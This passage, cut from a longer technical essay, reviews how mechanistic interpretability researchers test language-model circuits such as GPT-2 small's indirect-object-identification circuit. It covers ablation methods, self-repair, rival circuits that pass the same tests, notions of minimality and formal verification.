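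The IOI circuit scored well on faithfulness. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's value. It also passed the minimality test, though narrowly for some heads. With a suitable choice of $K$, removing any one head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's value.

Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each whole class of heads, and the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. They then built ten more subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap between the circuit and the model. The largest gap was 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and most had no obvious interpretation.

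The simpler 13-head circuit, which leaves out the backup and negative heads, scored within 0.1 of the full model. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would therefore have been preferred. Ablating whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the model's performance fell much less than the circuit's. The extra 13 heads made the circuit more complete on these easier tests but not under the adversarial search, where both circuits had similarly large gaps from the model.

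### Another measure called completeness

Researchers now also use "completeness" for a simpler measurement, in which they ablate the whole circuit and score the model that remains, $F(M \setminus C)$. If nothing outside the circuit contributes, this score should be no better than the score with every head ablated.

This is Wang and colleagues' test for a single subset, $K = C$, and a circuit can pass it while leaving out most of the mechanism. Suppose one early head sends information to ten later heads, which produce the answer. Ablating the early head destroys the behaviour, so that head is a complete circuit by the simpler measure. It fails Wang and colleagues' full test even when $K$ is empty, because it can't produce the answer alone. GPT-2 small's token embeddings would also pass the simpler test. Passing shows that the model can't do the task without this set, but the model may also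 need many other components.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose that a model's logit difference is 4 if head A or head B is intact and 0 if both are ablated, and that no other head matters. The experiments then give these results:

| Experiment | Logit difference | Circuit it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A alone, then B alone | 4 each time | No heads at all |
| Run A alone | 4 | A |
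| Run B alone | 4 | B |
| Restore A alone in a corrupted run | 4 | A |
| Ablate A and B together | 0 | A and B |

The circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, but it isn't complete in Wang and colleagues' sense, because with A ablated the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 4. The circuit containing both heads meets all three of their criteria. Each head counts as necessary because removing it changes the score once the other is gone.

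It is still unclear whether the circuit should include both A and B, because two different networks would produce this same table. In one, A and B both write the answer on every sentence, and later components need only one copy. In the other, A writes the answer, which stops B from writing it unless A is ablated. Without ablation, the second network uses only A.

An experimenter can tell the networks apart by ablating A while holding B at its value from the intact run. In the first network, B still contributes the answer and the score stays at 4, while in the second, B stays inactive and the score falls to 0. Restoring B alone in a corrupted run gives the same two scores, because B's ordinary activation carries the answer only in the first network. Recording from B on ordinary sentences, as in a matched interlevel experiment, would also show the difference.

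### How the method changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that an experimenter must make even when the circuit and the set of sentences are fixed: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what to replace the normal values with, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to do this to the circuit or to the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

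They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but measured its faithfulness by ablating nodes. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it. Ablating an edge changes what only one of those components receives, so an edge test can also remove connections between two heads that are both in the circuit.

Miller and colleagues think that ablating edges at the token positions named in the circuit most closely matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. On that test the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit's output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's did. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation also lowered them, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. The circuit scored better on sentences that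 mention the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on sentences that mention it second.

The percentage also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, and Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% this way. Averaging the percentages for each sentence instead gives 288%, because the second sentence scores 500%. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. More worryingly, scores also varied widely among ordinary sentences. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, so the 87% partly reflects sentences where the circuit's logit difference was too large offsetting those where it was too small.

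The choice of ablation can also change which connections appear to belong to a circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its true workings are known. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves them in place and the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation removes them and the connection looks essential. An earlier study had scored search methods that used resample ablation against the zero-ablation circuit, which lowered their scores. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same type of ablation as the search methods, all three methods they tested found it exactly.

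They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation. One who wants to know only how the model chooses between the names should use mean ablation. A realist about mechanisms can accept this by treating the reference values as part of the description of the phenomenon. But that reply doesn't cover all six choices, because whether to ablate nodes or edges and the order in which to average are unrelated to which behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

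### Deleting information without inserting any

Methods disagree partly because an ablation can both delete information and insert false information. If a researcher replaces a name mover's output with the output it had on a sentence about Alice, the model loses the information that the answer is Mary and receives the false information that the answer is Alice. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this insertion "spoofing". Spoofing can make a component look important even if the model barely needed its original output.

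Their remedy is to replace the component $A$ with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \text{do}(A = a)),\; M(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about which sentence the model was given. No other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss, because a random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses of the constants it might pick, and that average can't be lower than the best constant's loss. Any extra damage from zero, mean or ordinary resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

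On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, most of the damage from mean, resample and zero ablation was in excess of the damage from optimal ablation. For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation had 33% of the effect of mean ablation, 18% of the effect of resample ablation and 11% of the effect of zero ablation.

Optimal ablation also changed how Wang and colleagues' circuit compared with its rivals. Li and Janson searched for rival circuits with the lowest possible loss. Under mean or resample ablation, they found circuits with fewer edges than the original and about 85% less loss, which would make the original look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They take this as evidence for their method, reasoning that careful manual work probably found the components that matter. They are assuming that the circuit's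 26 heads are roughly right, so the result can't also count as evidence that they are. Because a fitted constant can supply anything that stays the same across sentences, optimal ablation, like mean ablation, tends to exclude standing conditions from the circuit.

### Self-repair

No choice of replacement value solves the problem of the two redundant heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They guessed that the model could compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random units so that the network learns to manage without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required.

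They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. At most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

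This happened because later layers compensated. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues then ask whether the component responsible for the answer is the one that produces it in the intact model or the ones that compensate after the ablation.

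Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate the head, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

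Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was seldom complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect hardly predicted how much ablating them would change the output.

Part of the self-repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from backup components. Before a transformer computes its logits, this step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a useful head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this explains up to about 30% of self-repair. Zero ablation can exaggerate the effect so much that removing a helpful head improves the answer.

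Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. Suppose the head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons usually accounted for much of this repair on any one token, but which neurons they were varied between tokens. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined.

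These causes have different consequences for a circuit's boundary. A backup head is at least a candidate to include in the circuit. A cancelling neuron is active in the intact model, so it belongs in the explanation of the answer's final logit even though it lowers it. Layer normalisation rescales activations whatever the task, so this effect is no reason to add a component.

Backups may not be a separate kind of component either. Rushing and Nanda report that on ordinary text the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups also started copying names. One explanation is that several heads can copy the name, and the earliest one to do so signals that it has been copied.

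Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits can usually tolerate self-repair, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when self-repair masks part of their effect. They concede that borderline components may be wrongly included or excluded. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to establish where a circuit ends, because the boundary depends on how those components are classified.

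### Searching for sets of heads

In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues try to deal with compensation directly. They patch a set of heads and pin some of the later components, which they call witnesses, to their values from the intact run, as in the experiment that separated the two networks with heads A and B.

In GPT-2 small, patching the backup name movers reduced the preference for the right name by 0.74, while patching the name movers reduced it by only 0.14. Ranking heads by these effects would put the backups in the circuit ahead of the heads they are supposed to back up. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over sets of pinned witnesses, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. The backups had a substantial effect in both comparisons, which suggests that they contribute on ordinary indirect object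 identification (IOI) sentences.

JuntaLearner searches for circuits without testing every set of heads. It gives each head an adjustable score, draws sets that favour high-scoring heads, patches each set, and raises the scores of heads in the sets whose patching did the most damage. The sets start large, so that the search has a chance of finding heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink. This produces a ranking of all the heads, and the top $\ell$ are the proposed circuit of size $\ell$.

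They judge these circuits on removal as well as isolation. Let $P$ be the pool of all candidate heads and $Y(S)$ the average output when they patch the heads in $S$ with values from an alternative prompt. Then, for a circuit $C$,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{Y(P \setminus C) - Y(P)}{Y(\varnothing) - Y(P)}, \qquad \text{kill} = \frac{Y(\varnothing) - Y(C)}{Y(\varnothing) - Y(P)}$$

Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit alone matches the intact model, and kill is 1 when patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every head. The performance that survives removing the circuit is $1 - \text{kill}$, which is the simpler completeness measure on a standard scale. It also equals the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. For the redundant heads, the circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1 but a kill of 0, because the rest of the model works just as well on its own.

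A high kill score may come from general damage to the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore remove the same heads while the model does other tasks, such as subject-verb agreement or adding two-digit numbers, and subtract the average harm to those tasks from the kill score. They call the result "net". It would be low for a circuit made of components the model needs for everything, even if the kill score were high.

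They also need one number for a ranking that yields a different circuit at every size. Two existing summaries plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so that a lower CMD is better. Both give equal weight to each percentage point of size, although nearly any half of the heads will do the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score (CRS):

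$$\text{CRS}(h) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, h(\ell_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $h(\ell_j)$ is the faithfulness, kill or net of the circuit of size $\ell_j$, and $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% of the heads to 10% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

Which ranking of components scores best can depend on the summary metric. On subject-verb agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour starting with the smallest circuits. Another recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the components, and then overshot the intact model. The second ranking had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a very slightly better CMD, while the first had the better CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

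Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in three models. The table gives the average CRS for each measure.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time, ranked by how much each helps | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Patching one head at a time, ranked by size of effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

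Without tuning for each task, the search over sets did hardly better than patching single heads. Its clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact patching. Pinning witnesses during the search lowered all three scores in two of the models and improved only the net score in Qwen3. One likely reason is that the evaluation pins nothing, so a circuit needs the backup heads to get a high kill score, while pinning selects the heads that produce the behavior in an undamaged model.

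The last two rows differ only in how they treat heads that work against the right answer. Ranking by size of effect brings strong opposing heads into the circuit, and all three scores fall.

### A circuit that outdoes its model

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026), Gao and Gao studied how language models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. Each example was a sentence followed by an invented label, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and the model then had to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, they identified about ninety "readers", which find examples of the right class and copy their labels, and 24 "brakes", which push the output away from the most recent label.

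No single head was necessary. Ablating the most important one reduced the model's lead for the right label by 0.14 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a lead of 1 nat makes one label about 2.7 times as probable as the other.) Ablating twenty readers together reduced the lead by 0.74 nats, and ablating the 24 brakes together raised it by 1.39. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating any one of 288 heads moved the lead by at most 0.12 nats, but ablating 24 of them together raised it by 1.90. Many small contributions can add up in this way without any backup heads, and a cut-off applied to single heads may exclude the whole group.

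To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and replaced the output of the others. Their first reference values were averages over natural text, and with those the named heads did no better than no heads at all. So many unusual values had pushed the model into a state unlike any it normally enters. With values from closely matched prompts, the test gave useful results. The figures below add the changes they report under resample ablation to the intact model's lead, in nats:

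| Heads left working | Labels like "foo" and "bar" | Labels like "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao write in summary that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the lead, but these figures work out to 49% and 59%. The 189-head circuit includes 110 heads that they found later, using real words as labels. When this circuit ran alone, the right label's lead was more than twice as large as in the intact model.

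The researchers replaced heads only at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. All earlier computation, including the step that attaches a class to each example's label, ran in the full model. The result therefore provides no evidence of where the circuit ends there.

Gao and Gao describe the 189-head circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads there does not hurt performance. But it is less faithful than the 79-head circuit by Wang and colleagues' definition. Its lead differs from the model's by 0.89 and 1.26 nats, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the 79-head circuit. The overshoot would improve CPR, worsen CMD and leave CRS unchanged.

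A circuit can beat its model only if the components outside it, taken together, work against the behaviour. Gao and Gao explain the overshoot this way, reporting that many of the late heads they left out reduce the right label's lead. Whether those heads belong in the circuit depends on what it is supposed to explain. They can be left out of an explanation of how the model can find the right label at all, but an explanation of why its lead is 0.55 nats rather than 1.44 has to include them.

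Gao and Gao's circuit contains some brakes and omits others, so neither answer matches the boundary they drew. But Wang and colleagues included both of the strong negative heads they found in the IOI circuit, although their 13-head circuit came closer to the model's score without them.

Heads outside a circuit can also make it look better than it is when their effects oppose each other. Removing the heads outside the 79-head circuit in layers 0 to 19 lowered performance on the "foo" and "bar" labels by 0.16 nats, while removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.09. If the two effects had been equal in size, they would have cancelled and the faithfulness score would have shown neither. Gao and Gao ablated the outside heads one band of layers at a time, which can reveal contributions that a single overall score hides.

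## Searches for rival circuits that pass the same tests

The 26-head IOI circuit scored well on faithfulness, but so did Wang and colleagues' 13-head alternative, and other sets of heads might too. If many different circuits pass the same tests, passing is little evidence that any one of them has the same boundary as the mechanism. Researchers have looked for rivals by sampling circuits at random and by searching for them deliberately.

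### Circuits drawn at random

A circuit might pass a test only because almost any circuit of its size would. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked this for six circuits. Two are in GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Two are in much smaller transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"), and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two are in transformers compiled from short programs, so researchers know how those transformers work.

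Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that stands unless the data make it implausible. In three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so the circuit passes if the data don't contradict that hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random input, the circuit outscores the model with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | Both compiled circuits |
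| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the intact model's | Both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge does more damage than removing a useless edge in over 90% of comparisons | Both compiled circuits, induction, docstring |

To get useless edges for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges. They assumed that a random path contributes nothing.

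Neither of the GPT-2 small circuits passed any of the three tests. A pass would have been weaker evidence than it sounds, because a test with too little data rarely detects a failure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 3 too high on half the sentences and 3 too low on the other half therefore passes, while one that scores 0.01 too low on every sentence fails.

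More lenient tests compare the circuit with random circuits. Shi and colleagues built these by adding random paths from the embeddings to the logits until each circuit had enough edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than those containing 30%.

Beating random circuits shows that not every large piece of the model would do, but a big circuit can pass this test easily. If every edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all the edges of a given 100-edge circuit only about 3 times in 100,000. Nearly every random circuit would therefore lack at least one of those edges, but a deliberately chosen rival might not.

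Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each circuit with that from removing random circuits of the same size. All four circuits from trained models did more damage than random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer stood out. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did even more damage than removing the whole model under resample ablation, but not under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage on removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

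Their minimality tests showed that about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. The trimmed circuits are rivals that lie inside the originals, so they cast doubt on where the boundaries were drawn but don't suggest a different mechanism.

### A pair of heads that cancel

More than one circuit can meet Wang and colleagues' three criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that when one circuit meets all three, a smaller one may too.

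Suppose that three heads add independently to the logit difference. Z contributes 4, X contributes 2 and Y contributes −2, so the model scores 4. The circuit containing only Z also scores 4, and ablating Z leaves 0 in both the circuit and the model. This circuit meets all three criteria, and so does the circuit containing all three heads. The larger circuit is faithful and complete because it is the whole model, and it is minimal because removing any head changes its score by at least 2.

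Niels and Iván also note that removing a component can make an incomplete circuit complete. In this example, the circuit containing X and Z scores 6, which is too high, and removing X corrects the score.

As with Gao and Gao's brakes, whether X and Y belong in the circuit depends on whether it has to explain the exact score or only the preference for "Mary". Both boundaries satisfy the three criteria.

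### Two IOI circuits with 4% of their edges in common

A more serious rival would do the task as well as the first circuit while sharing almost nothing with it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such rivals in GPT-2 small. They challenge what they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the assumption that each ability of a language model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. They think most work on circuits depends on this assumption without stating it.

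Their circuits are sets of edges, and in the main experiments they zero-ablate every edge outside the set. They use "sheaf" for a subgraph that still does the task under this ablation, without activations taken from another run.

The search gives each edge an adjustable score and trains these scores by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It minimises a weighted sum of four penalties. One is low when the circuit does the task, another when it has few edges, and a third when the rest of the model fails without it. Chen and colleagues took these three from an existing method and added a penalty for overlap with a circuit $R$ from an earlier run:

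$$\text{overlap penalty} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in R} p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of edges in the model, and $p_i$ is the score of edge $i$ converted to a number between 0 and 1. Keeping an edge from the earlier circuit adds to the penalty, which pushes the new circuit towards other edges.

For IOI they report this pair:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
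| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of sentences on which "Mary" gets a higher probability than "John", so guessing would score 50%. The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, most of them grammatical, the overlap between paired circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit scored above 91%.

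The IOI circuits share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, even though the search penalised sharing. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 edges, would share about 46. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that the overlap is close to chance.

When Chen and colleagues ran the IOI search 20 times with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 20 edges did, so different random starting points are enough to produce very different circuits. Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core. But 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edges, so even 11 is more than expected by chance. A set of 11 edges obtained by intersecting circuits also scored over 90% when run alone.

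The circuits overlap more in their components than in their edges, partly because each one includes a large share of the model's heads and MLPs. The low overlap in edges is therefore stronger evidence against a boundary drawn around edges than against a list of heads such as Wang and colleagues'.

ACDC, a widely used search method, also gave unstable results. It works backwards from the output and deletes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the model's predictions. The heads within a layer have no natural order, yet changing the order in which ACDC visited them changed the circuit. Redundancy would produce this effect, because if two heads can each do the job, ACDC removes the one it visits first and then has to keep the other. The circuits from different orders had 174 edges in common out of 608 in total with resample ablation, and 302 out of 6,951 with zero ablation.

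Another method, EAP, uses gradients to estimate the importance of edges. It produced different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences, and the overlap between the circuits fell further as they allowed larger circuits.

### Whether the intact model uses both circuits

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits, unlike backup heads, are "already present and active during standard model operation". If so, GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for indirect object identification.

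The accuracy scores can't show that the intact model uses both routes, because each circuit achieved its score with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero. The remaining components then receive inputs very unlike their usual ones. A researcher would have to check that each route carries the same activity in an ordinary run as it does alone.

The scores for the rest of the model are also hard to reconcile with A and B being independent mechanisms. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. Either B depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when most of the model is switched off.

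The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found is a clearer reason for caution. Starting from the 11 edges, they searched exhaustively for a smaller set and found one with only three: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With these three edges alone, the output favors "Mary" in 86.7% of sentences.

Head 10.7 seems an odd choice for solving the task, because it is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model. It probably works here because the three-edge circuit cuts off the inputs from which the head computes its queries and keys. Unable to distinguish positions, the head should attend to all of them about equally and lower the score of every name in the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score of "John" should fall more. This method works for IOI, but the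 intact head does not use it.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the three edges are necessary. When they removed any one edge from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but when they removed any two, it fell to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the route, so something other than the loss of the route must cause the drop after a second removal.

Deleting all three edges from the IOI circuits they had already found lowered the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. When they ran a new search without the three edges, they found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. The search succeeded again when they split the sentences into those that mention Mary first and those that mention John first, and looked for a circuit for each group. They conclude that the three edges look indispensable only because researchers treat IOI as a single task.

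However, splitting the sentences into groups makes the task easier. If Mary always comes first, a circuit can get every answer right by copying the first name, without detecting that John occurs twice. So the circuits for the separate groups may be mechanisms for a different phenomenon.

The choice of output measure also affects the overlap. Chen and colleagues ran another method, Edge Pruning, with two training objectives. When the objective was only to give the right answer, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6.4%. When the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34.0%. On the docstring task the figures were 10.9% and 34.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. A realist about mechanisms could reply that many circuits can meet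 a requirement as weak as preferring one name to another, and that a fuller description of the phenomenon leaves fewer of them. Even under the stricter objective, though, some circuits overlapped by only about 34%, so it did not single out one circuit.

Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as causally relevant and as one of many ways the model can do the task, and they do not reject the search for circuits.

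### A counting argument

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect rivals. Imagine sorting all possible circuits with $s$ edges into boxes according to their effects on the logits, rounded to a precision of $\delta$. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must share a box, and their effects are then almost the same. For a model with $E$ edges to choose from, the condition is

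$$\binom{E}{s} > \left( \left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1 \right)^{D}$$

where $B$ is the largest effect that a single edge can have and $D$ is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits recorded for each. If the boxes are crowded enough, some pair in the same box must also have few edges in common. Small differences in the logits don't change the answer as long as the model prefers it by a wide enough margin.

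The argument requires the effects of edges to add up almost linearly, and it leaves out layer normalisation. It also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption, and without it both circuits could be wrong in the same way.

The number of possible circuits also limits the argument. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP, so GPT-2 small has 156. This allows at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. With ten boxes for each recorded value, the boxes outnumber the circuits once the number of values, $D$, reaches 46. At that precision the argument covers at most 45 prompts, even if the researcher records only one logit difference for each. Using the finer edges from the experiments would raise this limit but not remove it.

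### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that passes, which might seem to settle the matter. But "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four and illustrate them with a toy network of six nodes. Its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 0 or 1. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The nodes compute:

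- $v_1 = x_2$
- $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$
- $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$
- $v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$

The network takes the exclusive or of all six values. Two equal values cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is always $x_2$. A set of nodes is faithful if the exclusive or of only those nodes also gives $x_2$ on every input. Of the 64 possible sets, 16 are faithful. The table shows how many of these 16 satisfy each notion of minimality.

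| Notion | Requirement | Example | Number of circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | all six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ | 1 |

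The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without $v_1$, even though it still works without $v_6$. The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ fails if any single node is removed, but it still works if $v_2$ and $v_3$ are removed together. An experimenter who removes one component at a time can therefore establish at most local minimality. The circuit $v_2, v_4$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and contains nothing unnecessary, yet it shares no node with the smallest circuit, $v_1$.

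Even the strongest notion does not guarantee a unique circuit. If heads A and B can each produce the answer alone, there are two smallest circuits. The smallest circuit may also leave out part of the mechanism. In the intact toy network, flipping the value of any of the six nodes flips the output, even though five of them are outside the smallest circuit.

Researchers who agree on a circuit can still disagree about what it computes. Suppose one unit is on when at least one of two inputs is on, a second unit is on only when both are, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The output is 1 only when exactly one input is on. A researcher could say that the output detects when the first unit is on and the second is off, or that it detects when the two units differ. These accounts agree on all four input combinations because the second unit is never on without the first.

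An intervention can distinguish them. Forcing the first unit off and the second on gives −1, which fits "the first without the second" if anything below one half counts as off. But a researcher could also relabel the second unit's low value as "on" and say that the unit detects "not both". No experiment could decide between the two labels, because they describe the same values.

### Proofs that cover every nearby input

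Most tests of circuits use a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use verification software to prove that a circuit stays close to its model over a continuous region, such as every image whose pixels differ from a given image by at most a small amount. They join the network to a copy of the circuit, feed both the same input, and have the software check whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. A related proof covers every combination of values that the components outside the circuit could take on inputs in the region, so researchers don't have to choose between replacing those components' values with zeros or averages.

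They tested this on small image classifiers. When they chose circuits by checking sample images, only 46.5% of the circuits for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 19.2% of those for MNIST (handwritten digits) stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. All of the circuits chosen with verification did, because the method guarantees it. The verified circuits were larger, averaging 19.2 components compared with 16.5 for CIFAR-10, and 15.8 compared with 12.6 for MNIST. Finding each CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes with verification and a quarter of a second with sampling.

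The same approach can guarantee a stronger form of minimality. A simple search goes through the components once and deletes each one the circuit can do without. This yields a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the toy network, because adding $v_2$ to the faithful circuit $v_1$ makes it unfaithful. It doesn't appear to be monotonic for the IOI circuit either, since Shi and colleagues saw it rise and fall as they removed more edges. Hadad and colleagues prove that their own standard is monotonic if the replacement values cover at least the same region as the inputs and any mixture of values from different inputs in the region counts as possible.

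Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to look for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components of which every faithful circuit must contain at least one. The redundant heads A and B, for example, form a blocking set only together. Under monotonicity, the smallest collection of components that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues listed only blocking sets with up to three members, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Sometimes a circuit they had already found matched that limit, so they knew that no smaller circuit could be faithful.

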